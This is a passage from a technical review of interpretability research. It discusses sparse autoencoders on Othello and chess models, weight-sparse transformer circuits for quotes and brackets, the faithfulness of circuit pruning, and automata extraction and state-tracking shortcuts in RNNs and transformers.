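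The sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect this. Suppose four of my discs usually appear together, and the network stores them along four perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. Four separate features incur a penalty of 4λ. One feature that points midway between the four directions rebuilds the same vector with an activation of 2, for a penalty of 2λ. Training will tend to produce the combined feature, even if the network stores each square separately and the next layer reads each one separately. The linear probes and the board edits show that these models do represent single squares as directions, so here the combined feature is a less useful description than the separate squares. The autoencoder may likewise merge separate directions for "the" and "physics text" into one feature.

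The table probably overstates the autoencoders' performance, because it reports the best result from hundreds of attempts. The published formula for reconstruction also picks the cut-off for an "active" feature separately for each board, which would raise the score further if the code does the same. But the gap between 0.95 and 0.08 is far too wide to come from these choices, and it rules out the idea that autoencoders would find a board in any set of activations. On chess, the autoencoders score 0.85 against the probe's 0.98, so they miss some of the model's information about the board. That fits with the poor results Davis and colleagues got when they tried to edit a chess model's board through autoencoder features.

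Some features concerned a single square, but others detected a rook threatening a queen wherever the two pieces stood, and many only tracked which tokens were present.

Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good by rebuilding error and sparsity, but the larger ones had better board scores, so these scores also measure something that the usual checks don't. Karvonen and colleagues used them to test a new penalty as well. The standard penalty is proportional to a feature's activation f, although the aim is only to limit how many features are active. They replaced f with fᵖ and lowered p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, the penalty for an activation of 32 is only twice the penalty for an activation of 1. The change improved on the standard method and roughly matched a design that takes more compute and decides separately whether a feature is on and how strongly.

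Even a perfect score on these lists would depend on which properties the researchers chose. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favorable to autoencoders. It reports that they reveal features composed of several parts better than probes do, with properties such as board edges in the early layers and changing discs in the deeper ones, while probes mainly find what is useful for classification. Both findings can be true, since recovering a known list of squares is a different task from discovering unlisted patterns.

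### Rules for each feature

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) tried to write down a rule for every feature. The model is smaller than Othello-GPT, with six layers, a stream of 128 numbers and a 6 × 6 board. When k moves are legal, 99.62% of the model's k most probable moves are legal, so it follows the rules almost perfectly.

Zhang trained two kinds of dictionary for each layer, with 8,192 features each. One is an ordinary autoencoder on the residual stream. The other is a transcoder, which learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer computes. Both replace the usual ReLU with a threshold, so a feature keeps its value if it exceeds a learned minimum and is zero otherwise. The penalty can then depend on the number of active features and not on their size, which avoids the shrinkage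 problem. Zhang trained each dictionary to preserve the model's predictions rather than its activations. With any one dictionary in place, the model's accuracy stayed above 99.2%.

For each feature, a decision tree was then trained to predict when the feature is active from about 700 yes/no facts about the game, such as the latest move, the discs it flipped and the contents of each square. The table gives the shares of features that the trees predicted with F1 scores above 0.99 and above 0.90. The shares for 0.90 are calculated from the counts in the thesis.

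| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang emphasises the steady fall at the stricter standard and concludes that early layers hold simple facts while later ones form complex representations. The first-layer features are indeed simple; one, for example, is active until somebody plays on either of two particular squares. At the looser standard, however, the last transcoder does better than the three before it. Singh and colleagues, who also accepted looser matches, found rule-like neurons most common late in the full-size model. The decline therefore depends partly on how exact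 the match has to be.

The percentages look better than they are for several reasons. Zhang analysed only the 258 features with enough examples, out of 543 that are ever active in the first-layer transcoder, so the 150 excellent matches are 58% of the analysed features but only 28% of the active ones. The trees could also be up to ten questions deep, and Zhang concedes that the deep trees for the last layer are hard for a person to understand. Finally, the trees were trained on equal numbers of active and inactive positions. If the test positions were balanced too, a rule for a rare feature could score well and still raise many false alarms in real games.

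The thesis also argues that any features without a rule must reflect the model itself, since the dictionaries preserve its play almost perfectly. This does not follow, because a dictionary trained only to keep the predictions intact may compute them differently from the model. The list of 700 facts may also be responsible, and Zhang's own comparison with larger ensembles of trees suggests that it accounts for 13 to 20% of the features.

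The interventions are more persuasive, although all six use a single game. In the first layer, Zhang swapped the activations of two transcoder features, one for "the latest move was square 32" and the other for the same statement about square 18. The probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

Changing a square was harder. In the fifth layer, Zhang switched off nine features tied to an opposing disc on one square. The probability of the move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, and switching off an unrelated feature had no such effect. But the probability of the moves that depend on the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, and the same change in the third or fourth layer did almost nothing. Information about the square evidently remains outside the nine features,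 and the dictionary alone does not show where.

### Back to InceptionV1

Circuit studies of InceptionV1 had stalled on polysemantic units, so the network was a natural place to try dictionary learning. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained autoencoders on its first five layers. She found curve features at orientations that no unit covers, as well as features within units that no one had been able to label. Unit 44 in the second layer, for example, splits into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters.

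The hardest case was unit 359 of layer 3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that the result depends on a setting the researcher chooses. In Othello, the pressure towards fewer active features seems to have merged squares that should be separate, so a stronger penalty does not always give a better result. For curves, drawn images provide an independent check, which Gorton used to confirm the orientations of her new detectors. She presents her results as examples and does not claim to have tested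 them systematically.

From layer 3a on, InceptionV1 splits each layer into parallel branches with windows of different sizes. She had trained on one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay within the branch that suited it best. But in an autoencoder trained on all of layer 3b, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with 5 × 5 windows. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so her main results still hold, but a dictionary trained on one branch will miss features that spread across several. The follow-up *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features that spread across layers as well.

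## Quote and bracket circuits in models trained with few weights

The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary depend on the dictionary's size and the strength of the sparsity penalty, so a circuit built from them partly reflects those choices. Gao and colleagues avoided the dictionary by training transformers in which as few as 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, hoping that the neurons and weights themselves would be interpretable enough to serve as the parts of a circuit.

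### Training and pruning

The training text was Python code generated by two versions of GPT-4. About 10 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, and 25 billion were closer to ordinary code. Each matrix started dense, and the procedure set more and more of its weights to zero over the first half of training. It also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network.

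Setting most weights to zero should help because a neuron with only a handful of nonzero weights cannot detect a concept spread over hundreds of channels (the entries of the residual stream). Training therefore favours keeping each concept in a few channels.

To find circuits, the team wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable was created as a set or a string.

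They then pruned the model separately for each task. A node is a single neuron, one entry of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node gets a trainable number that decides whether it stays in the circuit, and training minimises

task loss + k × (number of nodes kept),

where k sets the price of a node. A node that drops out keeps a constant activation, its average over the training text. The team usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

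At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Adding channels while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the models better at prediction and easier to prune. A larger model has more possible connections from which its few nonzero ones can be selected.

### Closing a string

In the string task, the text contains a string that opens with `("` or `('`, and the model has to produce the matching end. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening token. One detects a quote and is positive for both kinds. The other distinguishes the type and is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

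A head in a much later attention layer uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant. Suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening quote then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 0.94, of the attention. If the type is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.94 or −0.94 at the last position, which raises the score of the matching closing token.

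The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and the head's two channels connect to the rest of the network through only 41 edges in total, which made the team optimistic that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also tested whether the query is constant. Fixing it at one value throughout the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing it, so a constant accounts for most of the query's effect but not all of it.

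Weights connect the steps in this circuit, whereas the HTML feature loops in Anthropic's one-layer model depend on the tokens the model writes. The head's output also closely resembles the three-state machine for Python strings. Across ordinary training code, one channel it writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. The team chose this channel as an especially clean example, and not all channels are as clean.

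The 12 nodes do not explain how that channel returns to zero, because the task only involves strings that are still open. If a file contained two double-quoted strings and then an open single-quoted one, a head that attended equally to all three opening quotes would write (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33, and the model would close the string with the wrong mark. The full model must have some way to favour recent tokens. Gao and colleagues mention that some key channels in their models grow over the course of the text for this purpose.

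### Counting brackets by averaging

The bracket task asks the model to end a list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. The circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges in its simplified form and works in three steps:

1. The embedding of an open bracket (the vector the model looks up for that token) activates a bracket detector.
2. An attention head in layer 2 has a query close to zero, so it gives every earlier token the same share of attention. It therefore writes the average of the bracket detector over the context. The team calls the result the list depth.
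3. A head in layer 4 uses the list depth as its query. It has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the scores of real tokens. If the depth is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes nothing. If it is high, the head writes a signal for `]]`.

With a detector value of 1 at each open bracket and 0 at every other token, the list depth is

d = (number of open brackets) / (number of tokens).

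Suppose the layer 4 head multiplies d by 100 and the sink's score is 15, so the head switches on at d = 0.15. A short flat list with d = 0.10 gets a share of 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%, and a short nested list with d = 0.20 gets 99.3%. The table shows the results for other inputs.

| Context | Open brackets | Tokens | d | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | yes |
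| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | no |
| Short flat list after a comment with an unmatched `[` | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | no |

With these numbers, the circuit gets every nested list of 14 or more tokens wrong. A different threshold would not fix this, because the long nested list has a lower average than the short flat one.

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then found them in the model. An open bracket in a code comment made the model end a flat list with `]]`, and the unpruned model ended long nested lists with a single `]`. The error on long lists followed the activation of the list-depth channel. This is unusually good evidence for a circuit, because the test inputs differ from the ones used to find it and most people would not guess the failure from watching the model close short lists correctly.

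Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same averaging trick, but a model could lose track of an early bracket in a long text for other reasons, so the failure is weaker evidence of how dense models work.

An automaton tracking list depth would instead move up one state at `[`, down one at `]`, and stay where it is at a number or a comma, so a list of a thousand numbers would leave it in the same state as a list of three. The list-depth channel takes three recognisable values, for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested one. But every additional token pulls the average down, and the simplified circuit has no term that subtracts a closing bracket. The channel therefore measures the density of open brackets, which approximates depth well when texts are short. Testing whether transformers can learn exact transitions is easier with synthetic languages,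 because the researcher knows the automaton.

The diagram also simplifies the network. Attention in layer 3 repeats the layer 2 computation, so the team replaced its contribution with a multiple of the layer 2 output. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, while deleting the layer 3 contribution raised it by 0.004. The six channels in the circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task.

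The circuit for telling sets from strings, traced in a version of the task where the variable is always called `current`, also retrieves information from earlier text instead of updating a state. After `current = set()`, one head copies the variable's name onto the `set()` token. When the name appears again, a second head uses it as a query to find the token carrying the same name and copies the type from there.

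### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

The team tested each circuit in two ways. When they froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, the task loss stayed low, so the circuit is sufficient for the task. When they froze only the circuit, performance dropped badly, so the circuit is also necessary.

The researchers concede that these tests are less strict than causal scrubbing. In causal scrubbing, a node that supposedly doesn't matter should be replaceable by any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average. Two values that supposedly mean the same thing should also be interchangeable. For example, if a neuron is meant to signal only "inside a double-quoted string", replacing its activation of 2 with an activation of 5 from another such string should change nothing. The circuits pass this second test on only some tasks.

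*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on small models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models mostly had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable, but several results suggest that pruning can produce a circuit the model doesn't use.

One test used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Rita ran", the right answer was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Nothing in the training text would teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. The nonsense circuit's larger size is reassuring, but 30 nodes is still small for a skill the model presumably never learned.

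In the circuit for the real task, the pruned attention head spread its attention evenly, while the same head in the full model attended strongly to the name. The pruned version still worked because the value channels it kept were active almost only on names. Some nodes also changed meaning; for example, one responded negatively to female names in the pruned model and positively to male names in the full one.

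The most worrying result is that pruning can find a circuit that works differently from the full model. Drori pruned the model on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people in these sentences always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it must mostly use the first method. But of the 77 pruning runs that reached a low enough loss, many found a circuit that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on those sentences.

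Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising. He set removed nodes to zero because that gave smaller circuits, and says that replacing them with their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have been more faithful. His criticism matters most for the 16-fold comparison, which depends entirely on pruning. The bracket circuit has independent support because its predictions held in the unpruned model.

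### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single nonzero weights from MLP layers without using tasks or pruning. They asked whether a short description could specify when each weight matters.

For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those places and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To score a description f, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where f held:

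recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where f holds − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

The inverse is the same quantity computed with the weight kept only where f did not hold. A description's score is the smaller of its recovery and 1 − inverse, and must be at least 0.75.

For example, suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If keeping the weight only where f holds gives 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where f does not hold gives 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.9, so the description passes. A description that holds everywhere would score perfectly without being informative, so the researchers rejected any that held at more than half of all positions.

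A description may also fit coincidences in the text it was written from, so the researchers checked it on new text and then on ten further samples, where its average score had to be reliably high. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights whose descriptions passed.

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
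| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models scored higher with every threshold and every language model the researchers tried. The choice of language model could shift a rate by as much as 30 percentage points, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. According to the abstract, 12 to 31% of weights have such a description, but this range matches none of the columns. By the strictest figure, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still lack a reliable description.

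Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of parameters in sparse models can be explained, but they count the weights that are zero. In a model with 99% of its weights at zero, nearly all parameters would count as explained without any testing.

Most successful descriptions concern a single token. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. No description tracks a state such as "inside an open string", and Python functions that look at nearby tokens could hardly express one. The method can therefore miss weights that have a clear role. It also finds only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so it complements a circuit diagram but can't replace one.

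### Linking sparse models to dense ones

A sparse model is a different network from the dense models that people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges, which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns dense activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which does the reverse. The training loss penalises translation errors and bad predictions from mixed runs, which start in one model, pass through a bridge and finish in the other.

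A bridge translates a change to one readable channel in the sparse model into a change to many activations in the dense one. The team gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they found the channel for the quote type and calculated how its activation would differ for a single quote. When they translated that difference and added it to the dense model's activations, the probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit made the dense model more likely to write a colon after `return True`, as if the line had begun with `while`, but the effect was smaller.

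As with the Othello edits, this is causal evidence that the dense model uses the information at that point. It doesn't show that the dense model finds the quote type with two neurons and one head, because the sparse model learned to match the dense model's activations between layers and could compute them differently.

### Cost and scale

Leo Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast mainly because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect to train a leading model this way, but hope to reach the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, and use the results as a guide to circuits in larger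 networks. In a later post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to pretrain an interpretable model a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger sparse model, the size of GPT-2 Small with 26.77 million nonzero weights, and extracted circuits for four tasks, with mixed results. On two of the tasks, removing the circuit hardly hurt performance or even improved it, so the circuit wasn't necessary. This is a weak test of Gao and colleagues' method, because about a third of the weights were nonzero, rather than 1 in 1,000, and the run left out the limit on activations.

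In the same study, Yan and colleagues also started from a trained dense model and approximated a weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices, AB. Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. After they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way and adjusted the remaining nonzero values, the loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the sparse model trained from scratch. The method used less than 1% as much training text, and the circuits passed the necessity test on all four tasks. Yan and colleagues also tried it on Qwen3.5-27B, which has about 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix.

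In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made the attention sparse instead of the weights. They continued training two existing models with a penalty on the number of links between tokens. OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44% of its links while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. GPT-2 kept 0.22%, which is fewer than ten links per head in a text of 64 tokens. Circuits for individual tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. This method scales much better than training with few weights, but the MLP neurons and the weights are as dense as before, so an explanation as detailed as the quote circuit would still need another way to interpret the neurons.

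In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict which texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons recovered 95% of the model's probability for the next word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. But these counts include only MLP neurons, with all the attention heads left running, so they are not comparable with Gao and colleagues' 12 nodes, which include attention channels.

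Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test dictionary learning, since its true units are known. They trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one MLP layer and compared the learned directions with the ones the neurons write. The average cosine similarity to the closest match was 0.47 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder. Neither recovered the neurons exactly, even though each had as many features as the layer had neurons and the same limit of 8 active at a time.

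Weight-sparse training has not clearly moved past its original size limit. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge. Its wording is nearly the same as that of Gao and colleagues, though, so it may only be repeating their finding.

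## Models trained on sequences from a known automaton

Gao and colleagues had to analyze the parts of their bracket circuit to learn that it does not track depth exactly. With a synthetic language, researchers write the automaton themselves, train a network on strings it generates, and compare the network's answers with the true state after every symbol.

### Recurrent networks

Early work of this kind used recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one token at a time and keep a running vector h. With u for the current token's vector,

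hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, uₜ),

where training sets the weights in g. An automaton's transition rule, qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, sₜ), has the same form. Everything an RNN retains about the text has to pass through h, so researchers know where to look for the state.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked at single entries of this vector in networks trained to predict the next character of a text. One entry was on inside quotations and off outside them. Another changed steadily from the start of a line to its end, which would help the network predict the line break. Both examples were picked by eye, and they resemble single states or counters more than whole automata.

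Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) recovered complete automata from RNNs with L*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an unknown automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string on which the two automata differ.

Suppose the network accepts bit strings with an odd number of 1s, a property called parity. L* starts with membership queries on short strings:

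| String | Accepted? |
|---|---|
| (empty) | no |
| 0 | no |
| 1 | yes |
| 10 | yes |
| 11 | no |

The string 0 gets the same answer as the empty string, so L* assigns both to one state. The string 1 gets a different answer and needs a second state. From that state, a 0 changes nothing and a 1 leads back to the start. L* therefore builds a two-state machine, which is correct.

When two strings are both accepted or both rejected but belong to different states, L* tells them apart by their continuations, as Vafa and colleagues did with Othello boards. In the language of strings that repeat 01, for example, 0 and 00 are both rejected, but adding a 1 to each gives 01, which is accepted, and 001, which is rejected. L* adds such endings to its table as needed.

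Equivalence queries are harder, because no one can try every string. Adriaensen and Maene explain that Weiss and colleagues divided the space of running vectors into regions and treated each region as a state. This gave them a second, rough automaton to run alongside the proposed one. If the proposed automaton and the network gave different results for a string, that string became a counterexample. If one region matched two states of the proposed automaton, they split the region.

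### Extracting automata from transformers

A transformer has no running vector that it updates from token to token, so Adriaensen and Maene applied the method to the activations just before the output step. The transformer computes these activations from the whole string, so it reaches a region without passing through the earlier ones, but the regions can still act as states.

One-layer transformers were trained to predict the automaton's state after every symbol, using 10,000 strings of 32 symbols, and tested on strings of 100 symbols. The training was then repeated with only strings that belong to the language. The table gives average accuracy over the last ten positions of the test strings, for three networks per language.

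| Language | Accuracy, trained on all kinds of strings | Exact automaton recovered | Accuracy, trained on valid strings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 3 of 3 | 0% |
| Starts with 1 | 65.0% | 2 of 3 | 41.7% |
| Balanced brackets, depth 1 | 99.6% | 3 of 3 | 0% |
| Balanced brackets, depth 2 | 100% | 3 of 3 | 0% |
| Moves on a line of 2 squares | 100% | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Moves on a line of 3 squares | 95.0% | 3 of 3 | 99.2% |
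| Odd number of 1s | 45.8% | 2 of 3 | 47.1% |

The transformers in the parity row made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and did no better than guessing at the end of long strings, yet the method recovered the perfect parity machine from two of them. The equivalence check searches outward from short strings, where the transformers were right, so an extracted automaton describes the network only over the lengths the search covered. If the search reaches erratic behaviour, L* keeps adding states until time runs out and returns a large machine.

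The results in the last column have a different cause. In the language of balanced brackets, once a string has one closing bracket too many, no continuation can make it valid, and the automaton enters what Adriaensen and Maene call a garbage state. Valid strings never reach that state, so a network trained only on valid strings never learns it. For the first three languages in the table, the extracted automata were correct except that they lacked the garbage state. Languages without such a state were unaffected.

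This matters beyond toy languages because language models also train mostly on text that somebody considered acceptable. It also affects how researchers score networks. A common measure counts a string as rejected once the network marks one symbol as invalid, and ignores everything after it. A network that marks the extra bracket as invalid but then treats the string as still valid would get a perfect score.

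In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained an RNN to imitate a transformer's answers and final activations, then extracted an automaton from the RNN. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton's states then correspond to the RNN's internals, not the transformer's.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 languages. For the eight that the transformer learned perfectly, the automaton agreed with it on every test string. For four languages that it had not learned, such as binary numbers divisible by 3, agreement was 69% to 76%. They call this much better than chance, which they put at 50%, but if a transformer accepts 70% of all strings, a machine that accepts everything will agree with it 70% of the time.

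On parity, their transformer classified 50.1% of the strings correctly, and the automaton agreed with it on 99.6%. Yet the RNN that the automaton came from agreed with the transformer on only 49.9%. The most likely explanation is that the transformer and the automaton each gave the same answer to almost every string. This is plausible because Adriaensen and Maene had to guard against L* stopping at a one-state machine.

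The automaton for numbers divisible by 3 had around 30 states, although three are enough. Zhang and colleagues take the large machines as a sign that transformers memorise common patterns when they fail to learn a rule. They may be right, but L* produces large machines from any network that behaves inconsistently, whatever the reason.

### Shortcuts

Othello-GPT has too few layers to update its board once per move, and the same limit applies to transformers that track other kinds of state. A layer can use the previous position's state only if an earlier layer has finished computing it, so updating the state one symbol at a time would take 100 layers for a string of 100 symbols. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers with fewer layers track the state.

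One shortcut is to combine the symbols' effects before applying them to any state. In the parity automaton, a 0 means "keep the state" and a 1 means "flip it". Two flips make a keep, and a flip and a keep make a flip. For the string 10110100, the effects combine in pairs:

| Round | Combined effects |
|---|---|
| Input | flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, flip, keep, keep |
| 1 | flip, keep, flip, keep |
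| 2 | flip, flip |
| 3 | keep |

The whole string leaves the starting state unchanged, so its parity is even, which matches its four 1s. Each round doubles the number of symbols that one effect covers, so 100 symbols need only seven rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

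Parity has an even shorter solution, which needs one layer. An attention head with equal scores for every position computes the average of the bits, here 4/8 = 0.5, much as the bracket circuit averages its bracket detector. Together with the position, this gives the count c = 4. The MLP then has to turn the count into 0 for even and 1 for odd, and a sum of ReLUs can do that:

f(c) = c − 2 ReLU(c − 1) + 2 ReLU(c − 2) − 2 ReLU(c − 3) + …

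For c = 3 this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and for c = 4 it gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. Each higher count needs another term. If no training string has more than three 1s, the terms up to ReLU(c − 2) are enough to classify every training string correctly. But for a string with four 1s, a network with only those terms outputs 4 − 6 + 4 = 2 instead of 0. The automaton cannot fail in this way because it has only two states and never counts.

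Liu and colleagues also prove that shortcuts with a fixed number of layers exist for a large class of automata built from counters that wrap around (like parity) and memory cells that the input can reset. Tracking the order of five objects as they are shuffled falls outside this class. Such a shortcut for this task would settle a major open problem in complexity theory in a way that theorists don't expect.

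A proof that a solution exists does not guarantee that training will find it, so the researchers trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy, although individual runs were unstable. Some attention patterns matched the proofs. For the line of squares, for example, certain heads attended to the last time the marker hit a wall.

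The failures matched the counting explanation too. The parity models became less accurate when the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, and their accuracy dropped sharply on longer strings. LSTMs, a type of RNN, stayed perfect on both tests. Transformers could match the LSTMs when Liu and colleagues trained them to write down the state after each symbol and biased their attention towards recent tokens. Each step then needs only the last written state and the next symbol. These transformers carry the state in the text, as Anthropic's one-layer model does in its HTML loops, but they were trained directly to do so.

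### Two ways to track a shuffle

Liu and colleagues didn't claim that their trained networks use the constructions in the proofs. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested this more directly with a task about shuffled objects. Each token is a permutation, such as "swap the first two", and the model must give the order of the objects after every token. A result from 1986 shows that simulating any finite automaton can be reduced to this task with five objects. Li and colleagues mostly used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and trained it further on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects.

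To find out how the information travels, they changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changes the final order. They then ran the model on the changed sequence, but in one layer they restored the original activations at every position up to a chosen one. They checked whether this brought back the original answer.

If the model combines eight tokens, numbered 0 to 7, in the tree-like way described above, position 1 holds the product of tokens 0 and 1 after layer 1, position 3 holds the product of tokens 0 to 3 after layer 2, and position 7 holds the product of all eight tokens after layer 3. Restoring positions 0 and 1 is therefore enough after layer 1, but after layer 2 the restored stretch must reach position 3. The stretch doubles with each layer, whereas it would grow by only one position per layer if the model updated the state one token at a time.

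The trained models showed the doubling pattern, and linear probes accurately predicted the final order for sequences whose length grew exponentially with layer depth. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of step-by-step updating.

Some models combined the tree with a shortcut based on parity. A permutation is even or odd depending on how many swaps it takes, and a sequence is odd if it contains an odd number of odd permutations, as in the bit-string problem. Attention heads in these models' early layers attended to odd permutations, and a probe could read the sequence's parity there. With three objects, knowing the parity reduces the six possible orders to three, and a tree-like computation then picks one of them.

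Models with the parity shortcut generalised less well to long sequences, and could still get the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, while Pythia models tended to learn the plain tree if they had already trained on text and the parity version otherwise. Training first on parity alone pushed both GPT-2 and Pythia models towards the parity version.

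The researchers caution that each method must produce these patterns, but finding them doesn't prove that a model uses the method. Still, restored activations, probes and characteristic errors together are much stronger evidence than an automaton that reproduces the answers. It is not yet known whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary text.

The difficulty of the automaton also matters. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts problems into four levels: variables that a program sets once, variables it can overwrite, variables whose new value depends on their old one, and general finite-state tracking. Parity belongs to the third level, since each 1 replaces x with 1 − x. None of the pretrained models tested, open or commercial, solved that level robustly over long inputs. The paper also shows that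 even some second-level problems fall outside the class on which transformers are thought to generalise to longer inputs.

### Belief states

In the examples so far, the symbols have determined the state. In other processes, the symbols only partly reveal the state, as in poker, where some cards are hidden, so a predictor has to keep a belief state instead. Researchers usually generate such data with a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states at random and emits a symbol on each move.

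For each symbol x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probability of emitting x and moving from the state in the row to the state in the column. The belief η, written as a row of probabilities, changes to

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾).

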